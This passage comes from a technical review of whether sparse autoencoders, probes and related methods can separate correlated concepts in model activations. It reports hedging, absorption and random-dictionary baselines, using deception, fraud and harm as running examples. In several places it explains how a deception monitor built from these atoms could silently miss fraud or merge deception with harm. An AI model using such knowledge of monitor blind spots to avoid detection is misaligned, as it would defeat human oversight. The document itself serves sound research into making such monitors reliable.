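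In generated text, the SSAE's gender direction produced female pronouns at lower strengths than GemmaScope's, but it may have changed more than pronouns. In nine of the paper's twelve steered continuations of "The CEO of the tech startup announced", the CEO resigns, retires or leaves, which happens in none of the three unsteered ones. Twelve samples are too few to tell whether the direction contains more than gender or the model itself associates female chief executives with departures.

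### Concepts that affect different parts of the input

Leemann and colleagues rely on how each concept affects an image, without using paired inputs or assuming anything about how often concepts occur together. For example, a bird's wing colour and leg colour affect different pixels. If every concept controls its own set of pixels, the image has *disjoint mechanisms*. The sets may differ from one image to the next.

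The method uses the gradient of each learned reading, which measures how much the reading would change if each pixel changed slightly. Two readings that both mix wing and leg colour have overlapping gradients, because each responds to both sets of pixels. The method therefore searches for combinations of the activation's coordinates whose gradients don't overlap. Leemann and colleagues prove that this recovers the concepts up to permutation and scaling, however correlated they are, if the network is a "faithful encoder". This means that its activations are an invertible linear function of the concepts and are unaffected by pixel changes that no concept could cause.

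A weaker version, *independent mechanisms*, requires only that the gradients be perpendicular, which isn't enough to identify the concepts. If g₁ and g₂ are perpendicular gradients of equal length, then g₁ + g₂ and g₁ − g₂ are perpendicular too, because their inner product is |g₁|² − |g₂|² = 0. The same ambiguity arises when one gradient is always twice as long as the other, because rescaling the concepts makes the lengths equal. The theorem therefore requires the ratio of their lengths to differ between at least two images.

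The researchers tested both versions on Shapes3D, a dataset of simple coloured objects, after resampling it so that two properties were correlated. They scored the results from 0 to 1 by how closely each learned coordinate matched a single property. Across four types of image autoencoder and three correlated pairs, disjointness gave the best result in 11 of 12 cases. The largest gain was from 0.497 to 0.641, and in the remaining case disjointness lowered the score from 0.712 to 0.556.

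On a classifier's activations, ICA scored much higher than disjointness when the properties were independent (0.652 against 0.369). Under the strongest correlation tested, disjointness scored slightly higher (0.435 against 0.409). In another test, with normally distributed properties, disjointness lost its advantage once the correlation exceeded about 0.85. Leemann and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder had merged the two properties by that point.

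Disjointness is implausible for safety-relevant concepts. In the false assurance "the brakes are safe", the same words make the reply both deceptive and harmful. Words also can't change by small amounts as pixels can, although researchers can compute gradients with respect to the vectors that represent them. Deception and harm could have perpendicular gradients without depending on separate words, but there is no obvious reason to expect that they do. A language model also has too many concepts for its activations to be an invertible function of all of them. Leemann and colleagues recommend disjointness mainly for images and suggest that independent mechanisms may apply more widely.

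### Datasets selected for a concept

Text researchers can more easily control which examples they collect. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, combine an ordinary dataset with several others, each selected for particular values of one or more concepts. Let p(z) be the distribution of concepts in the ordinary data, and let z₁ be the level of deception. Selecting texts with deception near b, with some normally distributed error of variance σ², gives a new distribution proportional to

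p(z) exp(−(z₁ − b)²/2σ²).

The correlation between deception and harm appears only in p(z), which cancels when we divide the new distribution by the old. The ideal classifier for telling selected texts from ordinary ones therefore depends only on deception, even if most of the selected texts are also harmful. This relies on the theorem's assumption that the input determines the concept values exactly. If the input gave only noisy information about them, the classifier would also respond to harm, as an ordinary probe does.

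To recover n concepts, the method needs the ordinary dataset and at least n + 1 selected ones. For deception, sycophancy and harm, a researcher could select one dataset for each concept and a fourth for all three, making five with the ordinary dataset. For any two concepts, a dataset must also be selected for the first but not the second, and another for the second but not the first. Support variability has the same form, with "selected for" in place of "changed". The method doesn't require labels for which concepts determined each selection, and the number of datasets needed doesn't grow with the number of other concepts in the text.

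Rajendran and colleagues tested recovery on synthetic data with two to four concepts and found an MCC of 0.86 to 0.98. Their language-model experiment covered only truthfulness, so it did not test whether the method separates concepts. In LLaMA 7B, adding the average difference between true and false answers raised accuracy on a set of misleading questions from 25.7% to 28.8%, and a version that gave more weight to similar questions reached 29.5%. The model's prediction loss also rose from 2.16 to 2.41 with the plain average and 2.61 with the weighted version. The researchers argue that averaging over diverse pairs cancels other differences, but it does not cancel a confound that changes in the same direction as truth.

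For safety concepts, the weak point is the selection. If human raters judge harmful replies to be more deceptive than equally deceptive harmless ones, the selection also depends on harm. That dependence doesn't cancel, so the recovered "deception" concept will partly reflect harm.

*Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) uses datasets in which one concept has the same value throughout. If a method has already recovered the concepts up to a linear map, one of its readings might be ez₁ + cz₃ plus a constant, where z₁ is deception and z₃ is harm. If this reading must also stay constant across a set of honest replies, in which z₁ is fixed but harm varies, then c must be zero and the reading depends on deception alone.

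This argument holds under any dependence that leaves the other concepts free to vary in every direction. It doesn't require an intervention, since Ahuja and colleagues also allow researchers to select existing examples with a fixed value. With linear encoding, it also works for on/off concepts, for which the SSAE's guarantee fails. But some of the honest replies must be harmful. At r = 0.9 only 5% of honest replies are harmful, and at r = 1 none are, so the requirement would no longer rule out a feature that mixes honesty with harm.

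Honest replies are easy to collect, but the model may not represent them all as equally honest. If its activations encode the probability of deception given the text, as Liu and colleagues' theorem suggests, that probability may rise with harm even among honest replies. Forcing the reading to be constant across them would then produce a mixture of deception and harm that cancels this rise. Telling the model to lie also changes the instruction in the prompt, so it is not a clean intervention either. When an intervention only partly disconnects a concept from its causes, Ahuja and colleagues can generally guarantee recovery only of groups of concepts.

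### Possible, but not equally likely

A still weaker requirement is that every combination of concept values be possible, however unlikely. For example, if deception and harm each range from 0 to 1, every pair of values in that range must be possible. Wang and Jordan (2021) call this *independent support* in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*. Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022) arrived at the same idea separately in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*.

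When the possible values of two concepts fill a square, the shape of the data can reveal a mixture. The sum and difference of the concepts fill a diamond instead, so the possible values of one depend on the other. The only invertible linear mixtures that keep the square's sides parallel to the axes are those that reorder, shift or rescale the concepts. Ahuja and colleagues prove that the concepts can be recovered under this condition when the input is a suitable polynomial function of them. Wang and Jordan's theorem covers more general functions but requires several further conditions, which they tightened after other researchers found a counterexample to an earlier version.

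Requiring independent support can also rule out a mixture that a sparsity criterion would favor. For on/off concepts, the difference "harm minus deception" can be −1, 0 or 1, but it can't be 1 when deception is present or −1 when deception is absent. The dictionary with merged atoms therefore fails the independent-support test, even when it uses fewer atoms than the true one.

Wang and Jordan turn the condition into a score that needs no labels. The score is the distance between the region the data occupy and the smallest box around that region. In tests on four image datasets with correlations above 0.8, it ranked true features and mixtures correctly in 89% to 99.8% of cases. A common score for statistical independence was correct in 86% of cases on one dataset and 16% or less on the other three.

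Roth and colleagues require only that, for each pair of concepts, every combination of values be possible. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have more than a million joint combinations, but each of their 190 pairs has only four. On Shapes3D, adding this requirement to a standard image autoencoder raised its score from 70.7 to 91.2 out of 100 when the properties were independent. When one property was correlated with all the others, the score rose from 38.0 to 63.5, so correlation still made recovery much harder.

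Both groups tested images, and the assumption that concepts can occur in every combination is harder to satisfy in text. Deception and harm do satisfy it, since a lie about a surprise party is harmless and a recipe for poison can be honest. But many safety concepts restrict each other by definition. A reply can't fully refuse a request and fully comply with it, and if every request for help with a weapon counts as harmful, a harmless one can't exist. The possible values of such pairs don't fill a box, so a method that requires a box will return something other than the true concepts.

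Even when the condition holds, the evidence for it comes from the rarest examples. Roth and colleagues estimate the region from one small batch at a time. If lying and harm are each present in half the examples and have a correlation of 0.99, a batch of 64 has an 85% chance of containing no harmless lies, which makes that combination look impossible. Noise causes the opposite error, because a few stray activations can make an impossible combination look possible.

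### The assumptions side by side

Each of these results depends on its listed condition and, when researchers apply it to activations, on how the model encodes the concepts. "One-way" co-occurrence is the parent-and-child case.

| Assumption | Dependence it tolerates | How recovery fails without it | Can activations confirm it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear encoding | Any | No single direction represents the concept | Partly, with labels |
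| Labels that include discordant examples | Any correlation below 1, but noise causes a leak | The probe tracks a confound or a mixture | No, this takes labels for both concepts |
| Truth is the most prominent consistent property (CCS) | No guarantee, even at zero correlation | The probe tracks another property, such as a character's opinion | No |
| Uncorrelated concepts with unequal variances and perpendicular directions (PCA) | None | PCA returns mixtures | No, PCA readings are always uncorrelated |
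| Independent concepts, at most one normally distributed (ICA) | None | ICA returns mixtures without warning | Partly, since dependent readings reveal a failure |
| One nonnegative neuron per concept, with minimal activation | Some between classes, none within a class | Neurons mix concepts | Partly, since negative activations rule it out |
| Sparsity, with varied supports and strengths and a dictionary that keeps codes distinct | Any short of one-way or total co-occurrence | Atoms merge concepts, or different codes fit equally well | Only for the learned codes, not the true concepts |
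| Sparse changes between paired inputs, with support variability and continuous sizes | Any, if each concept sometimes changes without each of the others | Concepts that change together remain mixed | Only for the learned changes |
| Disjoint effects on the input | Any, if the model encodes the concepts separately | Mixtures can pass for concepts | Only for the learned readings |
| Perpendicular effects whose relative sizes vary | Any, if the model encodes the concepts separately | Rotated mixtures fit equally well | Only for the learned readings |
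| Datasets selected for different concepts | Any short of total co-occurrence | Concepts always selected together stay mixed, and biased selection adds a confound | No, it depends on how people chose the data |
| Datasets with one concept fixed | Any, if the other concepts still vary freely | The reading may include other concepts that are also fixed | No, equal labels don't guarantee equal encoded values |
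| Every combination is possible | Any correlation below 1, but not one-way co-occurrence | The method may reject the true concepts in favour of a mixture | Partly, but rare examples and noise can mislead |

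## Experiments on synthetic data with known concepts

The conditions for provable recovery concern the true concepts, which nobody can observe inside a language model. With synthetic data, researchers choose the concepts, their directions and how often they occur together. They generate activations from these choices, train an SAE on them and compare each learned atom with the true concept directions.

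An experiment on synthetic data can show that a method fails even when the linear encoding assumption holds exactly, and changing one quantity at a time can reveal the cause. The experiment can't show that a language model's activations resemble the synthetic ones. A method may fail because of a peculiarity of the synthetic data, or succeed because those data are cleaner than any real activations.

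### One atom for two concepts

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) begins with two concepts and an SAE with a single atom. The concept directions u and v are perpendicular unit vectors, and each concept has strength 1 when present. Concept 1 is present in 25% of examples. The ideal atom would be u, with no component along v. The SAE also learns a constant vector, the decoder bias, which it adds to every reconstruction.

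A short calculation predicts what happens. Suppose the atom is active exactly when concept 1 is present, always at the same strength. The squared error is then smallest when the bias equals the average activation without concept 1, and the atom equals the difference between the average activations with and without it. This is the same difference of means that mixed disobedience into a dishonesty direction. Here it equals

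u + [P(2 | 1) − P(2 | not 1)] v,

where P(2 | 1) is the probability of concept 2 when concept 1 is present.

| Relation between the concepts | Concept 2 when 1 is present | Concept 2 when 1 is absent | Predicted atom | Atom after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | u | u |
| Hierarchy: 2 occurs only with 1 | 20% | 0% | u + 0.2v | u plus about a quarter as much v |
| Positive correlation | 20% | 10% | u + 0.1v | Some v added, unless the sparsity penalty is strong |
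| Negative correlation | 10% | 20% | u − 0.1v | Some v subtracted |

In the independent case, concept 2 ended up in the bias with a strength of 0.2, as the calculation predicts. In the other three cases, part of concept 2 entered the atom for concept 1, which Chanin and colleagues call *feature hedging*. This happens even when the correlation is weak, at only about 0.13 in the positive case.

A stronger sparsity penalty helps only in that positive case. Concept 2 occurs alone in 7.5% of those examples, and an atom that contains some v is also active when it does, which raises the penalty. In the hierarchy, concept 2 never occurs alone, so mixing in v doesn't make the atom active more often. With a negative correlation, the atom's reading is negative when concept 2 occurs alone, so the encoder sets it to zero.

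The hierarchical case also has an exact solution when the atom's strength can vary. Suppose that concept 1 occurs alone in 30% of examples, both concepts occur in 10%, and neither occurs in the rest. An atom ℓ of length one reconstructs an activation y as (ℓ·y)ℓ, leaving a squared error of |y|² − (ℓ·y)². The average error is

0.5 − ℓᵀMℓ, with M = [[0.4, 0.1], [0.1, 0.1]].

The diagonal entries of M give how often each concept occurs, and the off-diagonal entries give how often both occur together. The error is smallest when ℓ is the leading eigenvector of M, the direction that M stretches most. This eigenvector points along about u + 0.30v and has eigenvalue 0.43. The average error is 0.07 for this mixture and 0.10 for the correct atom u, so training on reconstruction favours the mixture. If concept 1 instead occurs alone in 10% of examples and with concept 2 in 30%, the best atom is about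 u + 0.85v. Chanin and colleagues plotted the loss for both sets of frequencies and found its minimum between u and u + v, with or without a sparsity penalty.

Suppose concept 1 is deception and concept 2 is fraud, with every fraud counted as a deception. In the first example, the mixed atom's reading is then 0.96 for deception without fraud and 1.25 for fraud. A detector that raises an alarm when this reading exceeds 1 would catch all the fraud but miss every other deception.

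### When a specific atom replaces a general one

An SAE with enough atoms for both concepts can fail differently. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) use the term *feature absorption* for cases where an atom appears to represent a single general concept but stays inactive on some examples of it, and a more specific atom is active instead.

In the fraud example, the SAE can learn these two atoms:

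- The "deception" atom has the correct direction u, but its encoder reads u − v.
- The "fraud" atom has the direction u + v, and its encoder reads v.

When a reply is deceptive but not fraudulent, only the first atom is active, and the reconstruction is u. When it is fraudulent, the first encoder's reading is 1 − 1 = 0, so only the second atom is active, and the reconstruction is u + v. Both reconstructions are exact. The correct dictionary needs two active atoms for fraud, so absorption lowers the average number of active atoms from 0.5 to 0.4. The dictionary with absorption is the merged dictionary from the earlier sparsity calculation, in the case where concept 2 never occurs alone.

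Absorption makes it unsafe to monitor only the general "deception" atom. With these frequencies, the atom detects 75% of deceptive replies and raises no false alarms, but it misses every fraud. Someone who names the atom by reading the examples where it is active would not notice this gap, because all of those examples contain deception. A test set of ordinary lies would not reveal it either. Monitoring the fraud atom as well would close the gap, but only if the team knows that this atom exists and has a list of every other atom that has absorbed part of the concept.

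Hedging, which comes from reconstruction error and requires only a correlation, gets worse in narrow SAEs. Absorption comes from the sparsity penalty, requires a hierarchy and gets worse in wide SAEs, so a researcher who shrinks the dictionary to reduce absorption gets more hedging.

### Enough atoms in the toy, never enough in Gemma

When Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso gave the SAE two atoms, it recovered both concepts perfectly in the positively and negatively correlated cases, even with the weak penalty that had allowed hedging. So the shortage of atoms had caused the problem. But the test was mild, because in the positive case concept 2 occurred alone in 7.5% of examples and with concept 1 in only 5%, too few for merging to reduce the number of active atoms. The result doesn't show that a wide SAE would separate dishonesty from disobedience at a correlation of 0.9.

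To look for hedging in a language model, the same researchers added 64 atoms to a trained SAE, then continued training both the enlarged SAE and the original on the same text. If an old atom had contained part of a concept that now has its own atom, the old atom's direction should lose that part. The *hedging degree* measures how much the old atoms' directions differ between the two SAEs along the new atoms, minus the difference along 64 random directions. Absorption should leave the general atom's direction unchanged, so it shouldn't affect the measure.

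The researchers applied this to Gemma-2-2B, a language model with two billion parameters, using SAEs with 128 to 65,536 atoms. Hedging was much worse in SAEs with 4,096 atoms or fewer, but none scored zero. The baseline may be too lenient, though. Continued training probably moves atoms mostly within the directions where activations vary a lot, and new atoms lie in those directions more than random vectors do. Some of the measured change could therefore be ordinary training noise.

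A single example supports the hedging explanation. When the researchers added one atom to an SAE with 8,192, the new atom became active on links to style sheets in web pages. The old atom that lost the most of the new atom's direction was active on "rel", an HTML attribute often used for such links. Style sheets are one of several things that "rel" can refer to, so the two atoms had the kind of hierarchical relation that produces hedging in the toy model.

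### Matryoshka SAEs and their price

The main remedy for absorption is the *Matryoshka SAE*. Its atoms have a fixed order, and training requires the first few to reconstruct each activation on their own, then a larger group containing them, and so on up to the whole dictionary. If the "deception" atom is in the first group and the "fraud" atom is not, leaving "deception" inactive on fraud would make the first group's reconstruction worse. But the first group is in effect a very narrow SAE, so this method increases hedging.

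Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso try to balance the two errors. Hedging adds some of the specific concept to the general atom's encoder and absorption subtracts some, so the right weighting of the groups can make them cancel. In a toy model with one general concept and three equally common specific ones, giving the inner group a weight of 0.25 recovered all four almost perfectly. When the specific concepts appeared in 2%, 20% and 50% of the examples with the general one, no single weight worked for all three. The best compromise was 0.17, which left slight hedging for the most common concept and slight absorption for the rarest.

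They also trained Matryoshka SAEs with 32,768 atoms on Gemma-2-2B, giving each group 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. These did better than both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on several benchmarks, including one that tests how well a single atom detects a concept. The exception was the benchmark closest to the problem of correlated concepts. It trains a probe on data where two properties, such as profession and gender, always occur together, and tests whether removing a few atoms can correct the probe's bias. Scores on this benchmark were higher with heavier weights on the inner groups, and the researchers could not explain why. Users therefore have to choose a weight without knowing the true concepts, and the best value differs between benchmarks.

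*HiPACE* (2026) identifies another drawback, which is that specific concepts can disappear. In its model, each specific concept consists of a shared general direction plus its own perpendicular part of length α. Suppose that k specific concepts are present and each active atom adds λ to the training loss. The loss is kλ if each concept has its own atom, and λ + kα² if only the general atom is used, where kα² is the reconstruction error. The general atom alone gives the lower loss once λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1), which is 2α² for two concepts. If Matryoshka training fixes one atom to the general direction, each further atom reduces the error by α² but adds λ to the loss, so the specific parts disappear as soon as λ exceeds α². A Matryoshka SAE could then keep an intact "deception" atom but no longer distinguish fraud from other deceptions.

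In *C²R*, Jin and colleagues (2026) add a training term that rewards consistency across examples. They report less absorption with no loss of reconstruction quality.

### The wrong number of active atoms

A dictionary with an atom for every concept can still mix concepts if too few atoms may be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested this with five perpendicular concepts, each present in 40% of examples, so that two were present on average. One concept was positively correlated with the other four, which were otherwise uncorrelated. They used BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest coefficients across a whole batch, so the number of active atoms can vary between examples and have a fractional average.

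The SAE learned all five concepts correctly with an average of 2 active atoms, but not with 1.8, even though training started from the correct solution. The atoms for four of the concepts each gained some of the fifth, which was correlated with all of them, but none of each other. When the correlations were negative, these atoms gained a negative component of the fifth concept instead. Negative correlations may matter more in practice, because most pairs of topics in text rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that an atom for French poetry might contain a meaningless negative component of Harry Potter.

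The cause is again reconstruction error. Suppose an answer is both dishonest and disobedient, but the SAE can use only one atom to reconstruct it. An atom for dishonesty alone leaves out all of the disobedience, while one that also contains some disobedience recovers part of it. This helps more often when the two concepts are more highly correlated.

In a larger test, 50 concepts had randomly chosen correlations, with 11 present on average. An SAE with 11 active atoms learned the concepts exactly. One with 18 learned many correctly and mixed others, and one with 5 got every atom wrong. The SAE with 5 active atoms still had a lower mean squared error (2.73) than the correct dictionary limited to 5 active atoms (4.88). Researchers usually compare SAE designs by their reconstruction error at a given number of active atoms, so they would reject the correct dictionary here.

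Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a different measure for choosing the number of active atoms. If each atom represents one concept, most atoms should be nearly perpendicular to a typical activation, because most concepts are absent. If the atoms are mixtures, more of them will overlap with it. The researchers therefore compute the overlap between every atom and every activation, sort the values and take one well below the largest. In the toy experiment, this value was lowest when the SAE had the correct 11 active atoms. On Gemma-2-2B, the number selected this way also gave the best results for detecting concepts from a few atoms. By this measure, most SAEs in common use have too few active atoms.

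The remedy requires training a separate SAE for each candidate number of active atoms, and the toy sweep ran from 2 to 25 with five runs each. The measure was also nearly flat just above the correct number, so it locates the lower limit better than the upper one. More fundamentally, the toy model had as many atoms as concepts and more dimensions than concepts. In a language model, concepts far outnumber both atoms and dimensions, so hedging caused by the shortage of atoms may remain even at the best number of active atoms.

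*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) complicates this account. Its synthetic data contained 256 concepts, some or all of them in nested pairs, which should have caused merging. But no merging occurred, even when every concept belonged to a nested pair. Across ten settings with 20 runs each, the SAEs reconstructed the data almost as well as possible but recovered on average no more than 3.6% of the concepts in any setting. Atoms were only loosely aligned with the concepts, and the codes had roughly ten times too many active entries. Even the strongest L1 penalty tested left 48% of the entries active. Because these SAEs were never sparse enough for merging to offer an advantage, the result is little evidence about merging at the correct sparsity, but it does show that poor recovery alone isn't evidence of merging.

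### Failure without correlation

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a harder setting with 3,200 concepts in 100 dimensions. The concepts occurred independently, with 20 present per example on average, and each SAE had the correct number of atoms and average number of active atoms. All concepts were equally common in one version, while their frequencies in the other ranged from about 3 in a million examples to 6 in 100.

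The researchers also tested the same designs on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated concepts. They measured the cosine similarity between each concept and its closest atom, averaged over all concepts.

| SAE design | Concepts recovered, equal frequencies | Concepts recovered, unequal frequencies | Average best cosine, correlated concepts, 20 active | Same, 100 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
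| TopK | 99.9% | 43% | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% | 7–9% | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7–9% | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% | 0.31 | 0.38 |

When the concepts had unequal frequencies, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered almost only the most common concepts. A concept such as deliberate deception, which is probably rare in ordinary text, could be missing from the dictionary. Since the concepts were independent, correlation can't explain these failures. The Matryoshka design, a remedy for absorption, also had the lowest scores on the correlated benchmark.

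The test may be unusually hard because it used only 100 dimensions for 3,200 concepts, with 20 active. Barin-Pacela and colleagues' experiments suggest that recovering codes reliably at that setting takes about 200, even when the dictionary is known. But the shortage of dimensions doesn't explain why the three designs failed in the equal-frequency version, since TopK learned nearly all the directions from the same data. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on active atoms in each example, which leaves fewer alternative solutions.

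### Random dictionaries as a baseline

The true concepts in real activations are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with three restricted versions. The first had random atoms that stayed fixed while the encoder learned. The second let each atom move slightly, keeping a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The third had a fixed random encoder. In thousands of dimensions, a slightly adjusted random atom has practically no chance of matching any particular concept direction.

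The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active atoms on average. "Detection" is the accuracy with which the best single atom identifies a concept such as sentiment or profession.

| SAE | Variance explained | Detection | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Atoms kept near random directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random atoms | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
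| Fixed random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The editing test is the most relevant to correlated concepts. It replaces some coefficients for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still says Parisians speak French. A city's country and language usually go together, so a good score ought to require separate atoms for them. The nearly random dictionary scored as well as the trained one, and its atoms were almost as easy to interpret. A language model wrote a description of each atom, and a second one used the descriptions to predict where the atoms were active, with 88% accuracy for the nearly random atoms and 90% for the trained ones.

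Full training did improve the SAEs, which explained significantly more variance than the restricted versions in all 30 comparisons across two models and several layers. They also did significantly better on detection in 21 of 30 comparisons and on editing in 20 of 30. But a high score on its own is weak evidence that an atom matches a concept, since a dictionary with 73,728 random atoms will contain some that correlate with almost anything. Korznikov and colleagues recommend reporting the random baselines alongside every new design, which requires training three additional SAEs. Each took about 12 hours on one graphics processor in their experiments.

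### Familiar concepts in new combinations

A safety monitor will encounter combinations of concepts that were missing from its training data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this by dividing the concepts into two halves. The target concept occurred only with others from the first half during training, and only with concepts from the second half in the test. A classifier had to predict from the SAE's code whether the target's strength was above 0.5. Similarly, a monitor might be trained on deception only in sales conversations and then have to detect it in reports about computer code.

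The researchers compared SAEs with FISTA, a slower, classical algorithm for finding sparse codes. An SAE's encoder computes a code in one pass, using weights fitted to the training data. FISTA starts from zero for each activation and repeatedly adjusts all the coefficients until it finds the best sparse code for a given dictionary. It has no learned encoder, so its procedure for computing codes isn't fitted to the combinations of concepts in the training data.

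With the true dictionary, FISTA classified about 97% of the new combinations correctly at every size tested, from 50 to 10,000 concepts. Its codes also correlated strongly with the true concepts, though the paper gives the lowest MCC as 0.95 in one place and 0.83 in another. The activations therefore contained enough information to classify new combinations accurately.

Running FISTA on the dictionaries that SAEs had learned hardly improved recovery for most designs, because the atoms pointed in the wrong directions. TopK was an exception on small problems. With 100 concepts, its atoms had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true directions, and FISTA on its dictionary reached an MCC of 0.87 on new combinations. Only about half of the atoms that TopK's own encoder activated were correct, so the encoder was also a serious problem here. With 5,000 concepts, the dictionary was wrong too, and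 3% of the active atoms were correct.

With 100 concepts, increasing the training set from 100 to 100,000 examples didn't improve the SAEs. Two designs stayed at an MCC of about 0.35 to 0.45, and the JumpReLU design got worse. The proposed remedy, DL-FISTA, alternates between finding codes with FISTA and updating the dictionary. Its MCC rose from about 0.5 with 100 examples to 0.98 with 1,000. On problems with up to 500 concepts, DL-FISTA classified 92% of new combinations correctly, compared with 83% for a linear probe on the activations.

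DL-FISTA doesn't yet scale. With 10,000 concepts, its MCC fell to about 0.3, and it did worse than the probe at classification. Its training time was similar to an SAE's up to about 1,000 concepts but then rose to as much as 6,000 seconds. Computing codes is also slower, taking 100 to 300 iterations for each activation. On Gemma-2-2B, a DL-FISTA dictionary with 16,384 atoms reached an average accuracy of 95.8% on eight text-classification tasks, against 94.6% for a TopK SAE and 95.6% for a probe on the raw activations. None of these tasks withholds combinations of concepts, so they don't test the advantage DL-FISTA showed in the synthetic experiments.

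The withheld combinations also create less dependence than the correlated pairs of concepts that cause problems for lie detectors. With 100 concepts and ten active, each concept in the first half appears in about 18% of the training examples where the target is active. No single concept can therefore serve as a proxy for the target, whereas disobedience can for dishonesty when the two have a correlation of 0.9. Even where DL-FISTA succeeds, the experiments don't test it on such strongly correlated pairs, which are harder to separate.

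### Directions and activation patterns

*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* (2026) examines which of these failures would remain with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. It scores each possible atom by how far the projection of the unexplained activations onto it exceeds a sparsity threshold. In this analysis, the training objective itself can cause concepts to be merged or split. Absorption arises as atoms form one after another, because each atom changes what is left for the next to explain. The order in which atoms form can also cause different training runs to produce different dictionaries.

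An atom can recover a concept's direction without recovering its activation pattern (the examples in which the concept is present), and vice versa. In the absorption example, the "deception" atom has the correct direction u but is inactive on fraud. The hedged atom in the one-atom example is active on every deception but points along u + 0.30v. Steering a model requires the direction and an alarm requires the activation pattern, so the two uses need different tests.

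The two kinds of recovery coincide only under some conditions, for example when a single concept dominates each event that the atom responds to. Dishonesty and disobedience, with a correlation of 0.9, are far from meeting that condition. Even with a perfect dictionary, a ReLU encoder will get the pattern wrong if no linear score can reproduce it, the same limit Hindupur and colleagues described.

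## Language-model experiments with the correlation set by hand

Mueller and colleagues ran a language model on synthetic text rather than synthesizing the activations. They generated more than 382,000 training sentences from a grammar they wrote, so they knew each sentence's voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is an active, present-tense, positive sentence from the science domain.

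The four concepts are unrelated in the full set. To correlate two of them, the researchers drew subsets in which science sentences were positive more often than chance, with target correlations from 0.1 to 1.0. They ran the sentences through Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, trained each method on the activations, and tested it on 1,007 sentences in which the concepts were uncorrelated, so a method that had learned a mixture of concepts would score lower.

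The language models stayed fixed, so the experiment can't show whether a model merges concepts that co-occur in its own training text. These two models represented the four concepts separately, since linear probes reached near-perfect accuracy on their own concept and chance accuracy on the others. Any mixing at high correlations therefore comes from the method or its training examples.

The methods were labelled probes, three SAE designs (ReLU, TopK and SpaDE) and the sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE). The researchers also scored published SAEs trained on ordinary text.

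### Scores for recovery and disentanglement

The main score is again the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). For each concept value, such as "domain is science", the researchers pick the atom that correlates most strongly with the label on training sentences. They measure that atom's correlation with the label on the test sentences, then average over the values of each concept and over the four concepts.

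Joshi and colleagues matched each concept with a different entry, but here one atom can match two concepts. Suppose an atom adds two concepts together, so that its coefficient is 0 for a sentence that is neither scientific nor positive, 1 for a sentence that is only one of these, and 2 for a sentence that is both. About a quarter of the test sentences are scientific and a third are positive, so this atom has a correlation of 0.68 with science and 0.74 with positive sentiment. An atom that merges the two concepts completely therefore has an average correlation of 0.71 with them.

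Two further scores come from a table of how much each atom contributes to predicting each concept, in which every column adds up to 1. Here is a small example with three atoms and two concepts:

| | Science | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Atom 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Atom 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Atom 3 | 0 | 1 |

*Disentanglement* is 1 for an atom that contributes to a single concept and 0 for one that contributes equally to all. *Completeness* is 1 for a concept that depends on a single atom and 0 for one that depends equally on all. Each score is one minus the entropy of a row or column, with entropy scaled to equal 1 for an even spread.

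All three atoms in the example have a disentanglement of 1. Completeness is 1 for positive sentiment but 1 − log 2/log 3 = 0.37 for science, which is split between two atoms. If a single atom carried both concepts, completeness would be 1 for each concept and that atom's disentanglement would be 0.

### What happened as the correlation rose

Probes had the highest MCC by a wide margin. Their MCC stayed roughly steady up to a correlation of 0.5 and then declined. In a second experiment, which correlated past tense with passive voice, probes again had the highest MCC, but it dropped sharply from a correlation of 0.9 onwards. The researchers gave each binary probe equal numbers of positive and negative examples, but this balances only the target concept. At a correlation of 0.9, most of the science examples are still positive.

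The leak formula for least-squares probes gives a similar curve. With a noise level of t = 0.1, the leak is 0.06 at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.31 at 0.9. Part of the measured decline could be due to less varied training text, because the correlated training sets were subsets of the full one.

Among the methods without labels, the SSAE did best, and TopK also did well except on positive sentiment. The published SAEs scored about as well as the SAEs trained on the generated sentences, except on past tense, where they scored much better. Mueller and colleagues infer that researchers with a large enough general dataset may not need to collect data for particular concepts. But the published SAEs were not trained on data with the planted correlation, so their scores are not evidence that an SAE works well when its training data has one.

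The ReLU SAEs are a poor test of the theorems about sparsity because 40 to 50% of their entries were active. The TopK SAEs were much sparser. On Gemma, the share of variance they explained in the uncorrelated test sentences fell from 78% to 73% as the training correlation rose from 0 to 1.0.

All the SAE designs scored high on disentanglement and low on completeness. Most atoms responded to one concept, but each concept was spread over many atoms. For most designs, probes improved little beyond about ten atoms. A simple probe on the whole code recovered every concept. From these results, Mueller and colleagues conclude that the SAEs recovered the concepts up to a linear map but not up to permutation and scaling.

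### The curve at 1.0

Mueller and colleagues report that the SSAE's MCC "remains consistent until we reach correlations of 1.0", as its theory predicts. They note in a footnote that no method can separate completely correlated concepts without further assumptions. These two statements agree if the MCC drops at 1.0. If it stays flat there, the cause must be in the data or in the MCC itself.

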